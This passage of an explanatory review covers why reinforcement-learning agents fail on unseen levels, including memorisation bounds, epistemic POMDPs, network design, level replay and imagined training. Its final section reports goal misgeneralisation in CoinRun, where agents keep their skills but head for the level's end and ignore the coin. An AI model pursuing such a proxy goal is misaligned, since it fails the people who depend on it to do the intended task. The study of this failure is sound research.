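Bertran, Phielipp and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a level as a tree. The agent starts at the root and follows a branch with each action. The seed fixes what the agent observes and what reward it receives at every fork, so repeating the same actions in the same level gives the same result.

They illustrate the consequences with a kind of slot machine. Suppose it has ten levers. The first pays 1 point with probability 60%, and each of the others pays 1 point with probability 40%. The general rule is to keep pulling the first lever. But a single level fixes which levers will pay at every point in the game, and the chance that at least one of the ten pays is $1 - 0.4 \times 0.6^9 \approx 99.6\%$. An agent that knows the level by heart can therefore win almost every time:

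| Policy | Average per pull, training level | Average per pull, new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the first lever | about 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Use the memorised winning levers | 0.996 | 0.43 |
| Pull levers at random | about 0.42 | 0.42 |

On new levels, the memorised sequence is hardly better than random pulling.

With several training levels, the agent also has to work out which one it is in. It may be able to tell from the background, or from the layout, such as when only one level has two enemies before the first platform. Bertran and colleagues prove that, on the training levels, the best policy that identifies its level scores at least as well as the best policy that follows only the general rules. Over the full range of levels, the level-identifying policy can't do better than the general one and may do much worse.

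Their CoinRun experiment fits this. One agent trained on 500 levels and another on an unlimited supply, both for 256 million timesteps. On the 500 levels, the first agent scored 9.74 out of 10 and the second 9.14. On new levels, the first scored 7.47 and the second 9.05. The second agent also took about five timesteps longer on average to reach the coin in the 500 levels, in episodes of about 50 timesteps. Bertran and colleagues compare the first agent to a speedrunner, a player who has memorised a level and can take a running jump without checking where it will land. The time difference varied a lot between levels, so it is weaker evidence than the scores.

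### How much a policy reveals about its training levels

Bertran and colleagues also limit how far apart the training and test scores can be:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\left|V^I_\pi - V_\pi\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2C^2}{|I|} \times \mathrm{MI}(I, \pi \circ b)}.$$

$I$ is the set of training levels and $|I|$ is their number. $V^I_\pi$ is the policy's expected return on those levels, and $V_\pi$ is its expected return over all levels. $\mathbb{E}_I$ averages over the training sets that could have been drawn, and $C$ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible returns. $\pi \circ b$ is the whole policy, including $b$, which summarises what the agent has seen so far in the episode. $\mathrm{MI}$ is mutual information, which here measures how much someone could learn about the training levels by inspecting the policy.

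The limit is lower when there are more training levels or when the policy depends less on the particular levels it trained on. But the limit becomes useless even if the policy stores only a little information about those levels. CoinRun returns run from 0 to 10, so $C = 10$. With 500 levels, the limit reaches 2.27 points, the gap in the experiment, when the policy stores about 19 bits of information about its training set, or roughly two or three characters of text. If the policy stores one bit per training level, the limit is 1.18 times $C$ however many levels there are, which is more than the largest possible gap. Adding levels therefore lowers the limit only if the stored information grows more slowly than the number of levels.

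*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends this approach to agents that adapt to each new task. Its limit adds a term for the difference between the sources of the training and test tasks. The term for dependence on particular training tasks still falls as the number of training tasks grows, but adding tasks that are barely related to the test tasks may not help.

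Memorisation explains how maze agents could learn random rewards on 1,000 levels, and why Heist agents performed only as well as random play in new mazes. It doesn't by itself explain why some agents do worse than random play.

### How a visible problem becomes partly hidden

In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that shows exactly where the otters are. The robot can learn to read every map in its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to use the map. But if it can read fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek in new zoos. The new maps also show where the otters are, but the robot hasn't seen enough maps to be sure of reading them correctly.

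One test of this idea is a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and has to choose one of ten labels. A correct guess gives a reward of 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess gives a reward of -1, and the agent has to guess again for the same picture.

Suppose an agent labels every training picture correctly, but only 80% of new ones at the first guess. Suppose also that each reward counts 0.9 times as much as one a timestep earlier. Its expected return then depends on what it does after a mistake:

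| After a wrong first guess | Training pictures | New pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same guess | 0 | −2.0 |
| Guess at random from all ten labels | 0 | −1.05 |
| Try the other nine labels in random order | 0 | −0.77 |
| Always get the second guess right | 0 | −0.2 |

An agent that repeats its mistake loses $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \ldots = 10$ points in a fifth of its episodes, so it loses 2 points per episode on average. For the agent that guesses at random, let $L$ be the expected loss from the second guess onwards. That guess is wrong with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, the agent loses a point and faces the same situation one timestep later. So $L = 0.9(1 + 0.9L)$, which gives $L \approx 4.74$, and the expected loss for the whole episode is $0.2 \times (1 + 0.9 \times 4.74) \approx 1.05$.

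If the episode ended after one guess, as in ordinary image classification, all four agents would score −0.2. The rest of the loss comes from how they respond to a wrong guess. They don't learn a good response in training because they stop making mistakes on familiar pictures.

Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN to label 10,000 pictures, with up to 20 guesses per episode. DQN learned to repeat its first guess. Two variants did equally well in training but better than DQN on new pictures. One guessed at random after a mistake, and the other tried the labels in order from most to least likely.

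### The epistemic POMDP

Ghosh and colleagues model this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. They start with a prior, $P(\mathcal{M})$, the probability of each possible environment $\mathcal{M}$ before training. Each $\mathcal{M}$ is a complete environment with all its levels. In the guessing game, it is one way of labelling every picture, including those the agent hasn't seen. The training levels provide evidence $\mathcal{D}$, and Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior, $P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})$.

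In the epistemic POMDP, each episode begins with a random draw of $\mathcal{M}$ from the posterior. The agent sees the current state but not which $\mathcal{M}$ it is in. A policy's expected return is

$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim P(\mathcal{M} \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ is its return in environment $\mathcal{M}$. If the prior is right, this equals the policy's expected test return, so the best policy for the epistemic POMDP is also the best one to take into the test.

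*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds a new method on the epistemic POMDP and distinguishes this model from meta-reinforcement learning. In meta-reinforcement learning the agent faces a range of actual tasks, whereas the epistemic POMDP assumes one true environment and uses a range of possible environments only to represent what the agent doesn't know about it.

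The best policy across several environments may choose actions that are not best in any of them. Suppose an agent is equally likely to be in either of two environments. One action earns 1 point in the first and loses 2 in the second, another does the reverse, and doing nothing earns 0. An agent that can't remember what happened earlier in the episode should do nothing, because either action loses half a point on average. No combination of the best policies for the two environments would include that choice.

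### Memory and randomness

An agent with memory can use its wrong guesses to eliminate labels. In the guessing game without discounting, suppose the other nine labels are equally likely when the first guess is wrong. An agent that eliminates labels then makes one wrong guess per picture on average. The best agent without memory has to guess at random, choosing each label with probability proportional to the square root of the probability that it is correct. It picks the most likely label only 40% of the time and makes four wrong guesses per picture on average.

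*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must remember something that distinguishes them. But Bertran and colleagues warn that memory can also help an agent identify its training levels. This may be why CoinRun agents that had to work out their speed from memory generalised less well than those that could see it on the screen.

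Randomness helps only where the agent is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with a series of left-or-right choices that leads to an exit at either the far left or the far right. With ten choices, the best policy without memory picks a side at random and then keeps to it, so it succeeds half the time. If it also turns the wrong way 10% of the time at each of the nine later choices, it succeeds only 19% of the time. Choosing at random throughout succeeds about once in a thousand attempts.

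This account fits the earlier example from the maze game with diamonds, where one agent spent all 200 moves stuck in a corner, much like an agent repeating a wrong guess. It could also explain why sampling actions helped Keshari's agents in Miner but hurt them in FruitBot, if the FruitBot agents were mostly right and randomness only added mistakes. But the epistemic POMDP doesn't predict how many levels an agent needs, because that depends on the prior, which nobody knows how to write down for a game like CoinRun.

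### Four linked policies on Procgen

Ghosh and colleagues approximated the epistemic POMDP with LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies with PPO, each on its own random sample from the same 200 levels. When the sampled levels are consistent with more than one rule, the policies may learn different ones.

LEEP combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action, then rescaling the results to add up to one. If three policies always go left and the fourth always goes right, the combined policy goes each way half the time, whereas a simple average would go left 75% of the time. Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined one.

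The researchers tested LEEP on four Procgen games where earlier work had found large gaps between training and test scores. With the same amount of experience and five runs per game, LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's test score fell during training and ended below that of its random starting policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Also in Maze, four policies trained without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, and averaging the policies' probabilities did worse than taking the highest one.

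These results only partly support the theory. As Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, four policies only crudely approximate the full set of environments that fit the evidence. Combining several networks can also help for reasons unrelated to the theory.

Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, offer one such reason. They studied a robot arm that has to reach a target from different directions. New networks learned to copy a policy that worked in the training levels, and the researchers averaged their outputs. Under strict assumptions, including infinitely wide networks, they prove that the loss on new levels is at most proportional to

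$$\kappa\, c_1 + \frac{c_2}{\sqrt{N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of networks, $\kappa$ measures how far a test direction can be from the nearest training direction, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ don't depend on $N$. Averaging cancels some of the differences that come from each network's random starting weights, but it can't fill a gap between training directions.

Experiments with ordinary networks were consistent with this. A single network's test score rose from 0.39 with two training directions to 0.78 with four and 1.11 with eight, while its training score stayed at about 1.17. Averaging 100 networks raised the test score with four directions to 0.98, still below a single network's score with eight.

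### Counting every possible policy

Hoeffding's inequality can cover many configurations at once, and in principle the same reasoning can cover every policy an agent could learn. Tamar, Soudry and Zisselman (2021), in *Regularization Guarantees Generalization in Bayesian Reinforcement Learning through Algorithmic Stability*, apply it to an agent that tries to minimise costs. If the agent finds the best policy for $N$ training levels, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ its expected extra cost on new levels, compared with the best possible policy, is at most

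$$C_{\max}T\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

$C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per timestep, $T$ is the number of timesteps, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of possible policies.

The number of levels required grows only with the logarithm of $|\Pi|$, but $|\Pi|$ is enormous because a policy with memory assigns an action to every possible history. Even with two states, two actions and two possible costs, there are about $8^{10}$, or a billion, histories of ten timesteps, and so about $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ policies. Guaranteeing an extra cost of at most 10% of the maximum would take about 150 billion levels.

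Tamar and colleagues also prove that exponential growth with $T$ is unavoidable without further assumptions. In their example, each level has its own code of $T$ binary digits, which the agent sees one at a time, and the code determines the right final action. The agent can't infer the right action for one code from the right actions for others. If the codes are equally likely, a training set of $2^T$ levels will miss about 37% of the codes.

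### A penalty that makes training more stable

To get a better guarantee, Tamar and colleagues add a penalty during training that is lowest when the policy gives every action the same probability. The penalty makes training more stable, meaning that removing any one training level changes the resulting policy only slightly. The policy therefore can't depend heavily on the peculiarities of any one level.

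If there is a finite number of possible levels, and the rarest has probability $P_{\min}$, the extra cost is at most about

$$2\lambda T + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\max}^2T^2}{2N\delta} + \frac{24\,C_{\max}^3T^3|A|}{\delta\lambda N P_{\min}}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $|A|$ is the number of actions. A stronger penalty makes the policy more stable but also pushes it further from the best choices, which is why $\lambda$ appears in both terms.

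In the same small problem, with 100 equally likely levels, costs of at most 1 per timestep and 95% confidence, this guarantee requires about 13 billion training levels. Doubling the episode length doubles that number, but multiplies the number from the earlier formula by about a billion. Both numbers are still extremely high, given that a sample of 10,000 would include each level about 100 times.

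The theory fits the finding that a larger bonus for unpredictable choices improved CoinRun agents' test scores. But it can't explain why 16,000 levels were enough. Because CoinRun has so many seeds, $P_{\min}$ is tiny, and the guarantee would require many times more training levels than there are seeds.

### Separate limits for levels and practice

*Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that learn from fixed logs. For a simplified class of environments, and logs that cover each level well, it proves that the shortfall on new levels is at most the sum of two terms. One is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of levels, and the other to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of recorded episodes per level. More episodes on the same levels reduce only the second term.

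This matches what Mediratta and colleagues found in Procgen, where more data from the same levels barely changed the gap between training and test scores. But the proof requires a minimum number of episodes in every level, whereas test scores in their experiments kept rising even when the log averaged only ten transitions per level. The theory's conditions are sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

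Wang and colleagues also show that an agent can misjudge actions if its log doesn't record which level each episode came from. In one example, an action that earns 0.5 on average looks worthless because it appears in the log only where it fails. Two other actions earn nothing on average but look perfect because they appear only where they succeed. An agent that imitates the players in the log doesn't rely on the log's average rewards, which may help explain why imitation did best in the Procgen logs.

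### Similar levels can still be hard to learn from

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) show in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that whether agents generalise easily between very similar levels depends on what the levels have in common. They consider levels with the same states and actions, in which an episode lasts $H$ timesteps and earns at most 1 point in total. If the rewards and transition probabilities differ between levels by much less than $1/H$ at each timestep, generalising is trivial, because any policy earns almost the same return in every level.

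For larger differences, they define a condition called Weak Proximity. It limits how much rewards and transitions can differ, and requires a single policy that is close to optimal from the starting state of every level. Even so, finding a good policy can take on the order of

$$\min\left\{|A|^H, 2^d\right\}$$

queries, where each query tests one action in one state and $d$ is the number of values that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 timesteps and $d$ of at least 50, that is about $10^{15}$ queries. The result holds even if actions have the same effects in every level, each level is easy to solve by itself, and the agent can query any state without having to reach it. It is easy to find a path that works in one level, but finding one that works in all of them can require trying almost every path.

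Strong Proximity requires the shared policy to be close to optimal from every state, not just the starting state. If actions also have the same predictable effects in every level, an agent can then build a good policy one timestep at a time. It tries each action in a sample of levels, estimates the best return possible afterwards, and keeps the action with the highest average. Under Weak Proximity, the best way to continue may differ between levels, so a high average can be a return that no single policy can achieve.

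With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the resulting policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return, apart from errors in the estimates and in how close the shared policy is to optimal, if the number of levels sampled at each timestep is

$$n = \frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2H|A|}{\delta}.$$

For ten timesteps, two actions, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 95% confidence, $n$ is about 67,000, or 670,000 levels in total.

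Strong Proximity helps explain why Cartpole agents needed only one seed, since the best way to balance the pole from a given position does not depend on the seed. The theorem does not cover CoinRun, because the same jump can have different results in levels with different layouts. Malik and colleagues describe their positive result as preliminary and several steps away from practical use.

### Larger networks and rising training scores

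These theories don't explain the effect of network size. A larger network can represent more policies and store more about its training levels, so the limits on the gap between training and test performance, whether based on the number of policies or on mutual information, are higher for a larger network. But in CoinRun, the larger network did much better on new levels than the smaller one.

They also can't explain why training scores in CoinRun-Platforms eventually rose as the number of levels increased. If agents always found the best policy for their training levels, the average training score could never rise as researchers added levels, because no single policy can score higher on a whole set of levels than separate policies can on its parts. The rise must therefore come from how agents learn, including whether they find rewards at all. The guarantees of Tamar and colleagues leave this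 out because they assume training has already found the best policy.

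## What reduces the number of levels needed?

The larger CoinRun network did better on new levels than the smaller one and needed fewer training levels to do equally well, though theory can't yet explain why. Adding noise during training, choosing levels carefully, generating artificial experience, exploring more widely and using ensembles of policies can also make up for a shortage of levels. Some of these methods mainly narrow the gap between training and test scores, while others raise both scores.

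### Networks that save thousands of levels

The smaller CoinRun network has three convolutional layers. The larger one has 15 layers, with shortcuts that let information skip some of them. Cobbe and colleagues trained both for 256 million timesteps on each set of levels. These are their scores on new levels:

| Training levels | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | 66.6 |
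| 500 | 70.5 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 84.0 | 97.3 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | 97.8 |
| New level every episode | 90.0 | 98.3 |

When trained on 500, 1,000 or 2,000 levels, the larger network beat the smaller one trained on eight times as many. With 2,000 levels, it did about as well as the smaller network trained on unlimited levels. But with only 100 levels it had no advantage, so a better network seems to help only if the training levels are varied enough to learn from.

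An even larger version, with five residual blocks instead of three and twice as many channels per layer, did better still on 500 levels. Beyond that size, the gains diminished and training became much slower.

Larger networks also generalised better across Procgen. In hard mode with 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues compared the 15-layer network at one, two and four times its normal width. The wider networks learned faster and scored higher on new levels. The three-layer network, which had worked on CoinRun, almost completely failed to learn.

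### Average pooling and sharper images

A network can also generalise better after losing most of its weights. Trumpp and colleagues noticed this when a programming mistake shrank one layer of the 15-layer network to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still played well.

In the double-width version of this network, the convolutional layers turn a 64-pixel-wide image into an 8-by-8 grid with 64 numbers in each cell. The standard design passes all 4,096 numbers to a layer of 256 units, which requires about a million weights, 73% of the network's total. Trumpp and colleagues instead averaged each of the 64 numbers across the grid, which cut that layer to about 17,000 weights.

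Averaging discards much of the information about where things are, so the network is less able to learn a separate response for each position. When the researchers shifted the characters in an image, the choices of the network with averaging changed less than the standard network's. On Procgen's 200 easy levels, their largest network with averaging scored 17% higher in testing than the standard network and had 35% fewer weights. The standard network did better in CoinRun and Ninja, where the player's character is always in the centre of the image.

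Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, then gave both designs sharper images of the same scenes. The best result came from the averaging design at four times the normal width, with images 112 pixels wide. Its interquartile mean on new levels was 0.674, about 18% higher than that of the same design at double width with the usual 64-pixel images.

The standard network's best score was only 0.527, with 80-pixel images, and it did worse at higher resolutions. At 112 pixels, the grid grows to 14 by 14, so the layer that receives the flattened grid needs three times as many weights. With averaging, the number of weights stays the same.

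Sharper images helped most in games such as Dodgeball and StarPilot, where the agent has to track small moving objects. They still helped, but less, when agents had unlimited training levels. This suggests that agents benefited partly from seeing the game better and partly from relying less on the particular levels they trained on. Moving from 64 to 112 pixels makes training take about 2.7 times as long.

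### Penalties, masks and random actions

Regularisation covers a range of changes to training that discourage a model from fitting the peculiarities of its data. In 2018, Cobbe and colleagues tested several of them, along with two ways of adding randomness, on 500 CoinRun levels:

| Method | How it works | Effect on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight penalty | Adds a cost for large weights | Clear gain, best at a strength of 0.0001 |
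| Dropout | Switches off randomly chosen units during training | Smaller gain, best at 10% of units |
| Image masking | Covers random rectangles with random colours | Clear gain |
| Batch normalisation | Rescales each layer's outputs using the average and spread of the current batch | Clear gain |
| Random actions | Replaces some of the agent's moves with random ones | Among the two largest gains |
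| Entropy bonus | Rewards the agent for keeping its choices unpredictable | Similar to random actions |

The agents with added randomness trained for twice as long as those with a weight penalty, so the comparison is not perfectly even. But the agents with dropout also trained for twice as long and gained less than those with a weight penalty, so longer training is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

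Combining the weight penalty, masking and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than using one of them. The researchers suggest that all three address similar causes of overfitting. They also had little success combining randomness with the other methods, and could not identify why.

Masking is a form of data augmentation, which alters the training images so that the agent doesn't depend on incidental details. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) compared two later forms on all sixteen Procgen games, training on 200 levels for 25 million timesteps. Mixreg, which blends pairs of observations, raised PPO's average test score by 14%, and UCB-DrAC, which automatically chooses among several ways of altering the image, raised it by 30%.

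The effect varied greatly between games. UCB-DrAC tripled the score in Dodgeball, from 1.7 to 5.1, but lowered it in CaveFlyer from 5.4 to 4.6.

### Choosing the next level

Training usually samples levels at random, even after the agent has learned all it can from some of them. Prioritised level replay, developed by Jiang and colleagues, changes only which level the agent plays next, leaving the network and the images unchanged. It uses the agent's own predictions to score each level by how much the agent could still learn from it.

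At each timestep $t$, the agent predicts its future return, $V(s_t)$. The prediction error is

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. If the agent expected to fail and then found a coin, the error is large. The score for an episode of $T$ timesteps is the average size of these errors, with each one also counting towards earlier timesteps:

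$$S = \frac{|A_0| + |A_1| + \dots + |A_T|}{T}, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

Each $A_t$ adds up the errors from timestep $t$ to the end of the episode, and the setting $\lambda$ controls how far back an error counts. A level gets a low score if the agent always completes it or if it is far too hard, because in both cases the agent correctly predicts the outcome. The highest scores tend to go to levels that the agent completes only some of the time.

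Training then repeats these steps:

1. At the start of an episode, the program decides whether to use a new level or replay an old one. The chance of a replay equals the share of the training set that the agent has already played, so after 50 of 200 levels it is 25%.
2. For a replay, the program usually picks a level with a high score. Occasionally it favours levels that the agent hasn't played for a long time, because their scores may be out of date.
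3. The agent plays the level and learns from it as usual.
4. The program calculates a new score for that level and updates the ranking.

The probability of replaying level $i$ is

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j(1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j(c-C_j)}.$$

Rank 1 is the level with the highest score, $c$ is the number of episodes so far, and $C_i$ is the episode in which the agent last played level $i$. The Procgen experiments use $\beta = \rho = 0.1$. The top-ranked level then has 1,024 times the weight of the second, so it gets about 90% of replays. Once the agent can predict what will happen in that level, its score falls and another level takes the top rank.

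The following results are for new levels in easy mode. The last column converts the researchers' scores to Procgen's normalised scale:

| Method | Average score relative to PPO | Mean normalised return |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with levels drawn at random | 100% | 0.32 |
| With UCB-DrAC | 130% | 0.38 |
| With prioritised level replay | 128% | 0.41 |
| With both | 176% | 0.52 |

Two games where PPO barely scored, Dodgeball and BigFish, account for about two-thirds of the 76% gain from combining level selection and augmentation. The average gain in the other fourteen is about 30%. Even on the normalised scale, the combined gain was larger than the sum of the separate gains. The two methods therefore seem to address different problems, unlike the regularisation methods in CoinRun.

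Prioritised level replay was also the method behind the maze agent that needed only 6,000 levels to beat random draws from about 4 billion.

Other ways of choosing levels were less reliable. A method that favours levels where the agent's returns are changing fastest raised the average Procgen score by only 3% and lowered the score in StarPilot from 26.8 to 19.8.

In *Active Reinforcement Learning over MDPs*, Yang, Yang and Tang (2021) chose the levels where the agent was doing worst. Their method picked 200 levels from a pool of 400 in CoinRun, and training took 4 million timesteps, including those used to choose the levels. The agent completed 61.6% of new levels, compared with 61.4% for one trained on all 400 for 8 million timesteps. The method reduced the amount of training but not the number of levels needed, because it had to choose from the whole pool. The result also doesn't show that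 choosing hard levels was better than choosing at random, because the paper's figures for 200 random levels are identical to those for all 400.

### When designed levels drift away from the test

A program can also create new levels to suit the agent, an approach called unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" proposes a level, the agent plays it, and the program estimates the agent's regret, which is the best possible return on that level minus the agent's own. The teacher then looks for levels with higher regret. This avoids impossible levels, because regret is zero when no policy can score.

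Environment design, which generates new levels during training, may produce levels unlike those in the test. *How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning* (Garcin, Guo and Doran, 2023) measured how much an agent's internal representation revealed about its training levels, and found that agents tended to overfit more when it revealed more. Environment design lowered this measure more than choosing levels from a fixed set did, but the agents then did worse on the kind of levels the researchers wanted them to play.

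This is compatible with the mutual-information bound on the generalisation gap, which assumes that training and test levels come from the same distribution. An agent can learn little that is specific to individual training levels and still perform poorly if the test levels come from a different distribution.

*DRED* (2024) describes training mazes in which blue tiles lead to the goal, so an agent that learns to follow them can solve new mazes of the same kind. If a generator scattered blue tiles at random, following them would no longer work, and the agent could learn to ignore a useful clue.

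Garcin and colleagues' remedy is to train a generator on the original training levels. The generator is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each level into a short code and learns to rebuild the level from it. Changing the codes produces new levels that resemble the originals. In their experiments, this method gave significantly better test scores than either environment design or choosing from the fixed set. *DRED* takes a similar approach, combining such generated levels with adaptive selection. However, the generator learns only from the original levels, so a feature missing from all of them is likely to be missing from the new ones too.

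### Learning in imagined levels

A world model learns from recordings of play to predict what the game will show next, and an agent can then practise inside the model. Training the model needs only the recordings, not the control over the game that designing levels requires.

Güzel, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Imagined Autocurricula*, tested this on seven Procgen games. For each game they recorded 1 million transitions from 200 levels, played by a mixture of expert, mediocre and random policies. The agent never played the real game during training:

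1. A diffusion model learned to produce the next image by starting with random noise and cleaning it up in five steps, guided by the last four images and actions. Another network learned to predict rewards and the end of an episode.
2. The agent began each imagined episode from a recorded image. It chose actions and the models supplied the results, for between 5 and 22 timesteps in the version with random lengths.
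3. Half the time, the program picked a random starting image and episode length. Otherwise it used prioritised level replay to return to a promising start. Here the score counted only pleasant surprises, where things went better than the agent had predicted.

The researchers compared the agent with six methods that learned directly from the recordings. The table also includes a version that practised in imagined episodes without prioritised replay. All scores are for new levels in the real games:

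| Game | Best method without a world model | Random imagined episodes | Prioritised imagined episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | 5.31 | 5.36 | 6.20 |
| Ninja | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.15 |
| Jumper | 3.92 | 4.11 | 5.78 |
| Maze | 4.32 | 4.62 | 5.41 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.12 | 3.02 | 3.87 |
| Heist | 2.10 | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| Miner | 4.68 | 4.55 | 5.61 |

Adding random imagined episodes improved on the best method without them by an average of less than 0.1 points. Prioritising the episodes added almost a full point. Nearly all the benefit therefore depended on choosing which episodes to practise, not just on generating more experience.

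Every world model was trained on 200 real levels, so the experiment does not show how many real levels imagined episodes can replace. Each imagined episode starts from a scene in one of those levels and lasts at most a few dozen timesteps, so it is more like a variation on a recorded level than a complete new level. The method is also slow, with each training run taking about four days on one graphics card.

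### Narrower gaps and higher scores

In Procgen's easy mode, average pooling raised the training score slightly and the test score much more, so it mainly narrowed the gap between them. In hard mode, Trumpp and colleagues found that it clearly raised both.

The difference probably reflects how much room the agents had to improve. With sharper images in easy mode, most agents already scored about 0.9 on their 200 training levels, so nearly all further improvement had to be on new levels. For the widest network with averaging, the gap fell from about 0.30 with 48-pixel images to 0.23 with 112-pixel ones.

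The larger CoinRun network raised both training and test scores where they were not already near the maximum. With 2,000 training levels, it scored 97.8 in training and 90.9 in testing, compared with 92.7 and 75.6 for the smaller network. Prioritised level replay also raised both scores and narrowed the gap between them. These two methods help the agent learn the game, whereas the weight penalty and dropout in CoinRun worked mainly by reducing overfitting.

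Recent studies of Procgen's 200-level test have focused on networks and more stable training:

| Agent | What changed | Interquartile mean on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | More stable learning of expected returns | 0.39 |
| Klein and colleagues, ordinary geometry | Normalised features and a new way of learning expected returns | 0.35 |
| Klein and colleagues, curved geometry | The same changes, with game states in curved space | 0.40 |
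| Trumpp and colleagues, standard design | Wider network and slightly sharper images | 0.53 |
| Trumpp and colleagues, average pooling | Wider network, averaging and much sharper images | 0.67 |

The last result is the strongest here from 2025 or 2026, but it is slightly below the 0.70 that Jesson and Jiang's VSOP-3D+ reached in 2024 with a larger network and the last 16 images as input. The best scores from both periods therefore come from network design and richer input.

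Differences between papers also depend on the baseline each one starts from. PPO scored 0.27 in the study by Chen and colleagues but 0.53 with the wider standard network and sharper images, which is higher than their new algorithm scored. Older methods remain competitive. The 2020 combination of level replay and augmentation had a mean normalised return of 0.52, compared with 0.40 for Chen and colleagues' algorithm. PPO's mean was almost the same in both studies (0.32 and 0.33).

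A method can raise the average score across games and still do no better than random play in one of them. In Heist, random play earns about 3.15 points on new levels in easy mode, according to Keshari. Prioritised level replay alone scored 2.9 and UCB-DrAC alone scored 3.2. Only the combination of the two, at 4.9, clearly beat random play. Güzel and colleagues' imagined-level agent scored 2.91, which was 38% better than the best method without a world model. If they used easy mode, as their 200 training levels suggest, that score was still no better than random play.

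## What does a good score on unseen levels leave untested?

An agent that clearly beats random play on new levels may still not have learned the intended task, because test levels from the same generator share whatever the generator never varies. In CoinRun, a new seed changes the platforms, enemies and graphics, but the coin is always at the far right. An agent therefore earns the same reward for going right as for seeking the coin on every training level and every ordinary test level, so adding more seeds cannot show which of the two it learned.

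### The coin experiment

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents for 200 million timesteps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, with the coin in its usual place at the end of each level. Earlier CoinRun agents had needed far fewer levels to close the gap between training and test scores. To separate the coin from the end of the level, the researchers then put it at a random accessible spot in each test level. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and went on to the end.

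Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. They distinguish it from a capability failure, where the agent dies, gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

The share of coins collected is a poor measure of the problem, because the coin often lies in the agent's path. In a replication, *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023), an agent with the same amount of training got the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The agent's avoidance of monsters and lava could account for the difference. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin less often than a policy that could not see it, so the coin may have had some influence on them, but not much.

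The coin had also always stood next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than to keep going right. To test this, the researchers made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. PPO also trains a second output, which predicts future reward. Across 950 images, this prediction was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the permeable-wall test, the prediction peaked just before the wall. The agent had therefore learned to move right regardless of the coin, but to predict reward from the wall.

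### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes in the new environment. They compare two probabilities:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The term $p_{\text{agt}}$ averages over possible goals $R$ and measures how well the pursuit of some goal explains the agent's path. The term $p_{\text{dev}}$ measures how well simple rules $d$ explain the path, averaging over rules that react only to what is in front of the agent. Both averages weight each goal or rule by $\eta$, which is set beforehand. If the reward is low but $p_{\text{agt}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{dev}}$, the agent has misgeneralised its goal.

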